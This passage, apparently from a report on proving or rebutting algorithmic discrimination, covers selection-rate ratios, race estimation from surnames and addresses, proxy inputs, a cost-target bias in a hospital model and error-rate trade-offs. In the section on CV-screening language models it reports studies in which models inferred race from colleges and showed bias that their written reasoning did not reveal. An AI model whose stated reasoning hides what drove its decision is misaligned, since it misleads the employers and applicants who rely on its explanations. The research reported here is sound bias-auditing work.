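A measured difference in outcomes can depend on which stage of hiring is counted. Suppose a screening model passes 600 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, and recruiters then hire one in ten of those who passed from each group. The ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 1.0 among shortlisted candidates but 0.50 among all applicants. A fair final result can also hide an unfair stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that the overall result was fair. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Title VII protects the individuals whom the test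 had shut out, which means an employer can't excuse a biased model by correcting the totals later.

Pooling data from different branches or jobs can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves Black applicants at three-quarters of the white rate in each of its two branches; the overall approval rates for the two groups can still be equal.

| Branch | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Ratio |
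|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 540 of 900 (60%) | 340 of 425 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Strict | 30 of 100 (30%) | 230 of 575 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 1.00 |

Pooling figures across departments or branches can create a gap between groups. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, but most of the gap disappeared when statisticians compared men and women within each department, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Separate figures can also mislead. If a bank sets its strictest cut-off in the branches that serve Black neighbourhoods, comparing applicants branch by branch would hide the effect of that choice, which may be the practice a claimant should challenge.

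Comparing selection rates among applicants misses people who never applied. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a woman challenged Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The rules excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The Supreme Court let her rely on those national figures because women who knew they were too short might not have applied. An employer that advertises a minimum model score, or whose advertising system shows its vacancies mostly to men, could likewise select male and female applicants at similar rates even if many women were kept from applying.

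Applicants often decline to give their race, and if those who decline have a different success rate, the remaining figures will be inaccurate. Official data may also become scarcer, because in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their workforce. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, in Bloomberg Government, quotes a lawyer who finds this ironic, since such data can help either side in a lawsuit. These reports cover staff rather than applicants, so they cannot replace an employer's own records.

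### Estimating race from surname and address

Mortgage lenders must ask applicants about race, but federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask people who want a car loan or a credit card. Anyone testing those loans has to estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

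P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, so the surname alone gives a 50% probability that the applicant is Black. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. A Black person is therefore three times as likely as a white person to live there, which raises the probability to 75%. An analyst can either label everyone whose probability is above some threshold as Black, or count this applicant as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one.

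The method can be tolerably accurate for large groups even when it mislabels many individuals, and its errors can bias the ratio in either direction. In the lender's case, suppose it correctly labels 700 of the 1,000 Black applicants, misses the other 300, and wrongly labels 200 white applicants as Black. If these errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, the apparent selection rates are 34% for Black applicants and 49% for white applicants, and the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because mixing the groups hides part of the gap.

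But mistakes are often related to who gets a loan. BISG identifies Black applicants most easily in segregated neighbourhoods, which tend to be poorer. Suppose the lender approved 25% of the 700 it labelled correctly and about 42% of the 300 it missed, and that it mislabelled no white applicants. The apparent ratio falls to 0.51, which exaggerates the gap. A defendant is entitled to object to an estimate on these grounds, but the objection would be much stronger if supported by a check against a sample of people whose race is known, as mortgage records allow.

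Some lenders never test whether their models' outcomes differ between groups, which carries legal risk. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included failing to test its underwriting models for disparate impact.

### Comparing the model with the people it replaced

A lender with a ratio of 0.60 can still argue that its loan officers were worse, which is the strongest form of the model defence. If they used to approve 20% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the model has raised the ratio from 0.40 to 0.60, and 100 more of every 1,000 Black applicants get loans.

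Showing that a model reduced a disparity requires a fair comparison with the loan officers it replaced. If the lender also moved its applications online that year and attracted better-off Black applicants, their approval rate might have risen relative to other applicants' anyway. Ideally, the officers and the model would assess the same applications independently, or the lender would assign applications to one or the other at random. Few organisations do either before they switch to a model.

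Bartlett, Morse and colleagues compared mortgage lenders without running an experiment. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee many American mortgages against default and charge the lender according to a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Because the lender is covered against default and pays the same charge for every loan in a cell of the grid, credit risk can't explain why one borrower in that cell pays more than another. In a 2019 working paper, the researchers found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest on loans to buy a home, which is $158 a year on a $200,000 loan, and 0.036 points more to refinance. The gap was about 40% smaller among fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms.

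People still quote the 40% figure, but the published version, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), is less favourable to fintech lenders. It found that their gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The working paper suggested that lenders might be charging more to people who were less likely to shop around, which software can do as well as a salesman can.

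*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines the Paycheck Protection Program, under which private lenders made pandemic loans to small businesses. In an early version of the paper, Black-owned businesses were 12.1 percentage points more likely than similar businesses to get their loan from a fintech lender, when the average likelihood was about 17%. That difference might only reflect where Black owners chose to apply. However, when traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned businesses rose, which is better evidence and suggests that taking people out of the process can reduce bias. The government bore the credit risk, so lenders didn't need to predict default, and the study provides little evidence about models that do.

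Recent evidence from hiring is mixed. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), either a person or an AI voice agent interviewed about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines. Most applicants were assigned an interviewer at random. Those interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and about half as many reported gender discrimination. But people still made the hiring decisions, and applicants' reports of discrimination don't measure whether selection rates differed between groups.

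An, Huang and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 invented CVs for *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). The models favoured women and marked down Black men, enough to change their chances of passing a cut-off by roughly one to three percentage points. When Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to large American employers for a 2022 study, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The tasks differ too much to show whether models or recruiters are more biased, and the five models are now old, but these results hardly support a general claim that models are less biased.

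An experiment on lending, first released in 2024, found similar results. Bowen and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications with the applicant's race changed. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than white applicants with otherwise identical applications, and instructing the models to avoid bias greatly reduced the gap.

The effect of using a model instead of human judgement may vary too much between models for a general claim to be useful. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman built two kinds of CV-screening model from one large company's records. Both chose candidates who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters had picked. The conventional model chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, while the other, designed to try less familiar kinds of candidate, chose more. A lender or employer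 that relies on this defence therefore needs figures for its own model and its own staff.

#### Why a better record may not be a legal answer

If the lender has those figures, it has answered much of the moral charge, because it replaced a worse process with a better one. Calling that laundering would be unfair unless the lender used the improvement to avoid questions about the remaining gap.

The three steps of a Title VII case, as the Office of Legal Counsel describes them, start from the gap between groups that the current practice causes, and none involves comparing that practice with the one it replaced. Housing law is similar. A Black applicant whom the model wrongly refuses doesn't benefit from the lender having refused even more Black applicants in the past, and a loan officer might have approved her.

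The old figures can still help the lender. If the lender adopted the model because it narrowed the gap, that is evidence against an intent to discriminate. If the claimant proposes going back to loan officers as the less discriminatory alternative, the proposal fails because the gap was wider under them, though a better model could still qualify. The figures are also relevant to the remedy if the lender loses. Banning the model would send Black applicants back to the officers who approved 20% of them, so an order to improve it would probably help them more.

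## Testing the claim that the model ignores race, sex or age

A model can sort people by a characteristic even when that characteristic is not one of its inputs. A lender whose approval rates differ by race may argue that race cannot be the cause, because the model doesn't use it as an input. The claim about the inputs is usually true, and the developer can prove it by producing the list of inputs, but it doesn't rule out race as the cause.

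Suppose a town has two groups of 1,000 people and two postcodes. In the first group, 800 people live in postcode A and 200 in postcode B. In the second group, those numbers are reversed. A lender's model approves everyone in B and refuses everyone in A, which is the rule a lender would choose if it wanted to refuse the first group and could see only addresses. The model approves 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, an adverse impact ratio of 0.25.

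Removing the postcode would solve the problem here because it is the model's only input. Real models may have hundreds of inputs, many of which carry some of the same information as the postcode.

### The input fallacy

An input can look harmless by itself and still help to reveal a characteristic. Suppose the lender records only what device people apply on and when:

| | First group | Second group |
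|---|---|---|
| Phone, weekday | 500 | 0 |
| Phone, weekend | 0 | 500 |
| Laptop, weekday | 0 | 500 |
| Laptop, weekend | 500 | 0 |

Half of each group uses a phone, and half of each group applies on a weekday. Neither fact alone helps to guess someone's group, but the two together reveal it for every applicant.

A more common problem is that many inputs each hint weakly at a borrower's group. Suppose each of 25 inputs would let an analyst guess the group correctly 60% of the time. If the errors are unrelated, a majority vote among the 25 guesses will be right about 85% of the time. An analyst who tested each input separately and removed any that was right more than 70% of the time would remove none of them.

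The law professor Talia Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that controlling what goes into a model will keep it from discriminating. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), she tested this belief on a hypothetical lender. She used real mortgage applications from the Boston area, with more than 40 facts about each loan and borrower, and added simulated defaults. She trained a machine learning model to predict default using data on 2,000 borrowers, then applied it to 2,000 others.

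Gillis tested whether a lender's other data could predict a characteristic the lender had left out. She measured this with the area under the curve, which for age is the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen older borrower as more likely to be old than a randomly chosen younger one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions from the other inputs scored 0.84 for age (above or below the local median) and 0.9 for marital status. These inputs were mostly ordinary mortgage data, and records of what people buy would probably reveal more.

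She then removed race and the ten inputs most correlated with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and minority borrowers narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing happened only because a model with fewer inputs distinguishes less sharply between any two borrowers. In an earlier simulation, Gillis and Spiess (*Big Data and Discrimination*, 2019) found that restricting the inputs might hardly reduce gaps in the price of credit and might even widen them.

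A regulator could instead give lenders a list of approved inputs. But traditional inputs such as income also correlate with race. Lenders limited to them can also do little for people without a credit history, who are disproportionately from racial minorities. In 2010, about 11% of American adults had no credit record, and another 8% had one too thin or too old to score.

Because Gillis simulated the defaults, the size of the gaps she found is weak evidence about any actual lender. Her results for age and marital status don't have this weakness because they use what borrowers reported. But they don't show whether a model would use a characteristic it could reconstruct. Gillis thinks this depends on why the characteristic helps to predict default. If race helps only because it is correlated with savings, a model that has data on savings gains little from reconstructing race. Old age may affect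 repayment directly, because an older borrower is more likely to die before the loan ends, so richer data mainly make it easier to reconstruct age. As a lender's data improve, its claim to ignore race may therefore become more believable and its claim to ignore age less believable.

Gillis proposes that regulators run each lender's model on the same set of hypothetical borrowers and compare the results. That seems a better use of their time than arguing over a list of inputs, which HUD's proposed proxy defence would have encouraged.

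### Three tests and what they miss

An analyst who can run the model, and who knows or can estimate applicants' protected characteristics, can test the claim directly.

#### Predicting the characteristic

The easiest test is to repeat Gillis's exercise. The analyst trains a second model to predict a trait such as sex from the first model's inputs, then tests it on people who were not in the training data. If a well-built second model does no better than guessing, the inputs probably contain no useful proxy for that trait, which supports the defence.

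A high score is harder to interpret because it shows only that the information was available. In the postcode example, the analyst could guess an applicant's group correctly 80% of the time even if the lender's model gave postcode no weight. The test can also miss small groups, because a model may predict sex badly for most applicants but almost perfectly for graduates of women's colleges.

#### Changing one signal

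To test this claim, the analyst repeats Joe Collier's experiment at St George's by changing one detail that signals race, sex or age, such as the applicant's name, and comparing the two outputs. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the analyst needs to test many applications and run each one several times.

But the test cannot detect a proxy that the analyst leaves in place. If the analyst changed only the applicant's race in the postcode example, the decision would never change, so the lender would get a perfect result while approving 20% of one group and 80% of the other. The analyst could also change the postcode, but it is hard to know what else should change with it, since someone who lives elsewhere may pay a different rent. Changing names raises a similar problem because a name can suggest class or age as well as race.

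#### The input accountability test

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a test of whether the employer or lender had a good reason to use the input, which neither of those tests covers. They argue that an input may differ between groups as long as the difference reflects the quality that the organisation is entitled to look for.

They took their example from *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, the case about Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. The prison system said it needed strong guards, and the Supreme Court answered that it could have tested strength directly. In a simplified version, the job requires a strength of 60 out of 100, and twelve people apply:

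- The six men have strengths of 100, 90, 80, 70, 50 and 40. All of them meet the height requirement.
- The six women have strengths of 70, 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10. None of them meets it.

Height is correlated with strength here, so an employer could truthfully call it predictive. But the mistakes made by selecting on height all favour men. Two men who are too weak are accepted, and two women who are strong enough are rejected.

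The test splits the input into a part that the target explains and a remainder:

height = α × strength + ε

The analyst estimates α from people whose strength is known, then checks whether the remainder, ε, is related to sex. If it is, the employer should drop the input. Bartlett and his colleagues use a logistic regression for a pass-or-fail rule, but a straight-line fit illustrates the test. Given the applicants' strength, it predicts that 69% of the men and 31% of the women will pass. In fact, all of the men and none of the women pass. The remainder is 31 percentage points in the men's favour and 31 against the women, so height fails the test.

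Suppose the prison measures muscle mass instead. This measure also makes mistakes, but it makes the same number for men and women. It rejects one man and one woman who are strong enough, and accepts one man and one woman who are not. Four men and two women pass, which is close to what their strength predicts, so muscle mass meets the test. Women still pass at half the men's rate, as they would if the prison could measure strength perfectly.

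Bartlett and colleagues also simulated 800 prison employees. Compared with men, women cleared the height cut-off 35 percentage points less often than their strength would predict. For muscle mass, the difference was about one point, which chance could easily explain.

The test depends on an accurate measure of the target. If managers who underrate women supplied the strength scores, an input that penalised women in the same way could pass. Bartlett and his colleagues suggest repeating the test with a second measure, which exposed biased performance ratings in their simulation. Very large samples can make an input fail over a tiny difference, a problem that also arises when comparing selection rates. With two million simulated employees, muscle mass failed over a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point. The basic test also checks inputs one at a time, so it would miss the phone-and-weekend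 combination. Its inventors say they could extend it to combinations but leave the details for later.

Gillis objects that the test is so strict that even traditional credit inputs would probably fail it, which might leave lenders unable to vary their prices at all. This is a serious problem, and it arises partly because default is a crude measure of risk. Two borrowers can carry very different risks and both repay. If one group is riskier on average, some of that difference won't show up in the record of defaults, and the test will treat it as an unexplained difference in income or credit score. The test therefore works best for a job with a few requirements that the employer can measure well, and a failure in lending is weaker evidence against the lender.

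### When using a proxy breaks the law

If a test shows that age affects the result, the defence that remains depends on how age got into the model.

A model may use age because someone programmed it to. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), it programmed its software to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and rejected more than 200 people as a result. HR Dive reports that one applicant gave her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later she applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but paid $365,000 to settle them.

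Journalists often describe *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* as a case about AI, but Seyfarth, a law firm, points out that the complaint alleged only a fixed rule about dates of birth. The legal question is therefore easy, because a rule that explicitly uses a protected characteristic is disparate treatment. Blaming the software would not help the employer, since a person had to enter the two age limits.

An employer might instead remove the date of birth and screen by year of graduation *because* it tracks age. This is masking, and it is still disparate treatment because the purpose is the same, but the purpose is hard to prove. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he qualified for a pension. The Supreme Court held that years of service are not the same as age, so a decision based on them is not automatically age discrimination. It left open a claim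 against an employer that targets people close to a pension on the assumption that they are old. To prove the purpose, a claimant would look for emails about the choice of input and for evidence that the input predicts nothing useful apart from age.

Under British law, using an exact proxy for a protected characteristic can be direct discrimination, whatever the purpose. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim for free. Women then reached pension age at 60 and men at 65, so when a husband and wife, both 61, went to the pool, only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had only meant to help pensioners.

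Often nobody chose the proxy, because the model learned it in training. In the United States the claimant will then usually need a disparate impact claim. An employer would have to justify the disparity, but a car lender that did not intend to discriminate would probably win under the current federal rule, even if its model relied heavily on proxies.

A lender may later discover the proxy and keep it. Judge Lin held in *Mobley* that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it, but a court might reasonably question why the lender kept an input after being told that it adds almost nothing to accuracy and considerably widens the racial gap.

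### Apple Card and Earnest

In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him a credit limit twenty times his wife's. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported a tenfold difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, answered that its algorithms "do not know your gender".

That answer could not have settled the matter. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and ended its inquiry with the *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* notes that women and men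 with "equivalent credit characteristics" had comparable outcomes.

A lender scores each applicant's own credit history, so spouses who share bank accounts and other assets may get different offers. A wife who is only an authorised user of her husband's credit card, for example, may have a much thinner record than he does. Many of the couples who complained had assumed that spouses with shared assets should get the same offer, according to the findings quoted in Pixel Envy's *New York Department of Financial Services Finds Goldman Sachs Did Not Violate*.

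The comparison of similar applicants is good evidence that Goldman did not treat women worse than men with the same credit records, but weaker evidence about proxies. A fixed model without sex as an input gives the same result to any two people with identical inputs, so comparing applicants who match on every input would find no discrimination by the postcode lender either. The finding on disparate impact therefore matters more to a claim about proxies. Goldman did well because the department could check the outcomes for hundreds of thousands of people, and those outcomes supported its case. The department still criticised poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, as Banking Dive reports. The companies also dropped a rule that had made approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

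The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest, a student lender that settled with the state in 2025, used a model that included the cohort default rate, which is the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The rate doesn't mention race, but the attorney general alleged that using it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white ones to be refused or offered worse terms. A lender that uses this rate, much like one that uses postcodes, judges applicants partly by what other people from the same place did. The attorney general also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, which people had openly chosen without relying on a model to find it.

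In the settlement, Earnest agreed to test its models and keep written policies for them. No court ruled on the allegations, so it remains unproven that the input was unlawful. Earnest could truthfully have said that its model did not use race as an input, but that would not have answered the complaint. Goldman could point to outcomes that a regulator had checked, whereas Earnest had allegedly not checked its own.

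### Language models that read CVs

A developer can remove the column for race, sex or age from a table of loan applications, but a language model that screens CVs reads the whole document, including details that can suggest these traits, such as the name, the college, the clubs and the gaps between jobs. Most researchers test these models by changing the name, and their results differ on which groups the models disadvantage.

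In a 2024 study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used more than 500 real CVs to test three models that match CVs to job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and women's names in 11%. These percentages show how often one group did better, not by how much, so even the 85% figure could reflect many small advantages.

Tests of chatbots, including An, Huang and colleagues' experiment, have mostly found a preference for women. In 2025 David Rozado gave 22 language models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations. Each pair had one CV with a man's name and one with a woman's, and he swapped the names to cancel out any difference in quality. In about 30,800 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so order had a larger effect than sex.

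When Rozado asked for a separate score for each CV, women's advantage was negligible. The difference between scoring and choosing probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. If a model has to pick one of two equally good candidates, a tiny preference can decide the choice every time, but it would hardly show on a ten-point scale. An employer that ranks people against each other may therefore get a biased result from a model that looks fair when it scores them one at a time.

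The wording of the task also affects the results. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Simple instructions not to discriminate seemed to work until the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

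Other research has found older patterns of bias. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 CVs for people with men's and women's names. It made the women younger and less experienced, and when it rated CVs it gave the highest marks to older men. Hayate Iso and colleagues reported in the same year that recent models were less biased over race and sex than earlier ones, but were still significantly biased over where candidates had studied. This is not very reassuring for a claimant, because a college can be a proxy for race.

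An employer can't dismiss a preference for women or Black candidates as harmless. Title VII protects men and white people too, and in *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the direction of the bias changed with the model, the prompt and the form of the question. An employer needs to run the test on the model it uses now, with its own prompt and job descriptions. Deleting names beforehand may not be enough. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from a candidate's college and become biased. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this, so an employer can't rely on a model's explanation of why it preferred one candidate to another.

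## Testing the claim that the model is accurate

A lender, employer or hospital may lose a discrimination case even if its model is accurate. The model may accurately predict the wrong thing, or predict well for most people and badly for one group. If it is accurate for every group, the law may still not accept its prediction as a reason to refuse someone.

### Accurate at predicting what

Suppose a hospital runs an extra-care programme for its sickest patients. Two groups of patients are equally ill, but the first group costs $8,000 a year per patient to treat and the second costs $6,000, perhaps because patients in the second group live further from a specialist. The hospital's model perfectly predicts each patient's cost for the next year. The programme admits patients whose predicted cost is above $7,000, so it takes everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

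The hospital could truthfully tell a patient in the second group that the model has never been wrong about anyone's costs. But the programme is for sick people, and the hospital can't tell from the model's scores which of these patients is sicker. The model has no errors for more data to correct, so the hospital needs a different target variable.

Cost is still an understandable choice, because insurers record it for every patient, illness has no single measure, and sicker patients usually cost more.

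#### The Obermeyer study

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this mistake in a commercial model that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra care. They had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. They could also see the model's inputs, its scores and what happened to the patients afterwards, which outsiders rarely can.

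The developer had excluded race. The model used the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the next year's total cost. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Among patients scoring at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. The researchers then simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold for being automatically put forward with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

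The model was largely accurate at predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poor transport, doctors' prejudice and patients' distrust of doctors, but can't tell from their data how much each contributed.

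To see how much the target mattered, they trained three new models in the same way on different targets and looked at the 3% of patients whom each scored highest:

| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
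| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could have defended any of the three models as reasonably accurate, yet the choice among them nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help.

Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

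The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost, and the model still did not use race as an input. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients under the old target and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%.

The finding is strong, although the 46.5% comes from a simulation, not a real programme. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of illness, because people who see doctors less get fewer diagnoses. If the Black patients saw doctors less, the real gap was larger. The hospital's best reply would be that the programme existed partly to save money, so cost was the right target. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, but point out that such programmes work mainly by preventing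 emergencies. Avoidable cost would therefore have been a better target for saving money.

#### Health-care models and rules by 2026

These records are more than ten years old, so they can't show that a hospital's model in 2026 has the same flaw. But they give the hospital a reason to check its target, which has become easier to do. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that used the records of only 1,024 patients to identify the bias in a cost target and help choose a fairer one.

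Doctors have also changed some inputs. Until 2021, the standard American equation for estimating kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay them from joining a transplant waiting list. Kidney specialists then adopted an equation without race. In 2023, the national transplant network told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed.

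Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools". According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, the term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, but excludes software for tasks such as scheduling and staffing. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025. The rule doesn't prescribe particular steps, according to a letter the health department, HHS, sent that January.

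The duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, so it is poorly suited to finding those with a badly chosen target. It would probably cover the model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but only because that model used age and sex. A cost model that used no protected characteristics could fall outside the duty, although the regulation's general ban on discriminating through such tools would still apply.

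A federal court struck out the regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS confirmed in a June 2026 notice that the rest remained in force. In July, HHS removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. LeadingAge describes that step as limited to Title VI, so it did not change the Section 1557 regulation. But Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* points out that later civil rights laws, including Section 1557, followed Title VI's disparate impact model. A hospital may now argue that Section 1557 also forbids only intentional race discrimination. When HHS announced the July change, it said it would still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. Even before July, the American College of Radiology had found HHS's plans for enforcing the rule on decision tools unclear.

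*HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that HHS is also loosening its certification of health software, which leaves hospitals to vet AI tools themselves. Hospitals have sometimes failed to do this. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent evaluated it. According to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, which a doctor who sees one alert at a time can't work out.

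### Accurate for whom

An overall accuracy figure mostly reflects the model's accuracy for the largest group. If a model is correct for 95% of 9,000 white applicants and 70% of 1,000 Black applicants, its overall accuracy is 92.5%.

Some models are less accurate for some groups than for others. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review of research, describes models for predicting asthma whose error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children. One reason was that 41% of the poorer children lacked relevant records, against 24% of the others. Another study in the review found no meaningful difference between racial and ethnic groups, so a claimant can't assume there is a gap. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) reports that SCORE2, which European doctors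 use to predict heart disease, performs differently by sex and age, and less well in the Netherlands for people of non-Dutch origin.

Splitting the accuracy figure by group is only a start, because a model can make two kinds of mistake. A lender can refuse someone who would have repaid, or accept someone who defaults. In this invented example, the lender refuses everyone whom its model flags as risky:

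| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 300 |
| Refused | 250 | 500 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 125 (50% of refusals) | 250 (50% of refusals) |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 125 of 800 (16%) | 250 of 700 (36%) |

The lender can correctly say that a refusal means the same thing in both groups, because half of the people it refused in each group would have defaulted. An applicant from group B who would have repaid can answer, also correctly, that the lender refuses such applicants more than twice as often in group B as in group A.

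The conflict comes from the groups' different default rates. Let p be the share of a group who would default, V the share of refusals that are correct, and T the share of defaulters whom the model catches. The share of good borrowers whom the lender wrongly refuses is then:

F = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V] × T

If V and T are the same in both groups but p is higher in one, F must also be higher in that group, unless the model catches no defaulters or every refusal is correct. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* explains that "equal opportunity" means people who qualify have the same chance of acceptance in each group, and that "equalized odds" also requires the same rate of wrongful acceptances. This lender fails both tests, because good borrowers have a 64% chance of a loan in group B and an 84% chance in group A.

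A lender shouldn't lose a case merely because its model can't satisfy conflicting measures, but it also shouldn't be allowed to report only the most favourable one. Comparing people with the same score is more revealing, as it was for the lender whose model ignored rent payments. The lender could also collect better information. Di Bello and Gong studied these conflicts with a computer simulation and concluded that improvements in a model's performance come from richer information.

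Error rates by group are least useful for disability, which covers many small and very different groups. King and Mrkonich (2016), in *"Big Data" and the Risk of Employment Discrimination*, imagine a hiring model that scores applicants higher for buying books online. It might misjudge blind applicants, who may find electronic media less accessible than print. They wouldn't know to ask for an adjustment, because nobody had told them that the model used their book purchases.

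#### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The last row of the table shows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender doesn't know. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants with short credit histories a 15% chance of default, and the lender refuses them all. If the true figure is 6%, the lender can't discover the mistake from its own records, because they show repayment only for the people it accepted. The model may be very accurate for those people.

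Missing outcomes can also make a model underestimate risk. Suppose loan officers used to refuse most people with short credit histories but accepted 50 who had a guarantor, and only two defaulted. If nobody recorded the guarantors, a model trained on those files may estimate a default risk of about 4% for everyone with a short credit history.

Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, warns that employers have few opportunities to correct a model's errors and that feedback can make the bias worse. If a model rejects everyone from a certain college, no graduate of that college will get the good performance review that might change the model's scores.

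The more applicants a lender refuses, the less it knows about how many of them all would have defaulted. If it accepted 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 defaulted, it knows only that between 35 and 335 of the 1,000 would have defaulted if all had received loans. To narrow this range, it could lend to a random sample of people whom the model would refuse. If 200 applicants with a predicted risk of 15% got loans and 12 defaulted, their true default rate would probably be between about 3% and 10%, so the model would have overestimated their risk. The test costs money, because some of those loans will fail. A cheaper method is to look up how refused applicants did with other lenders, although this leaves out anyone whom every lender refused.

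Obermeyer and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the hospital had health records for patients whether or not they joined the programme.

### Whether the prediction is a lawful reason

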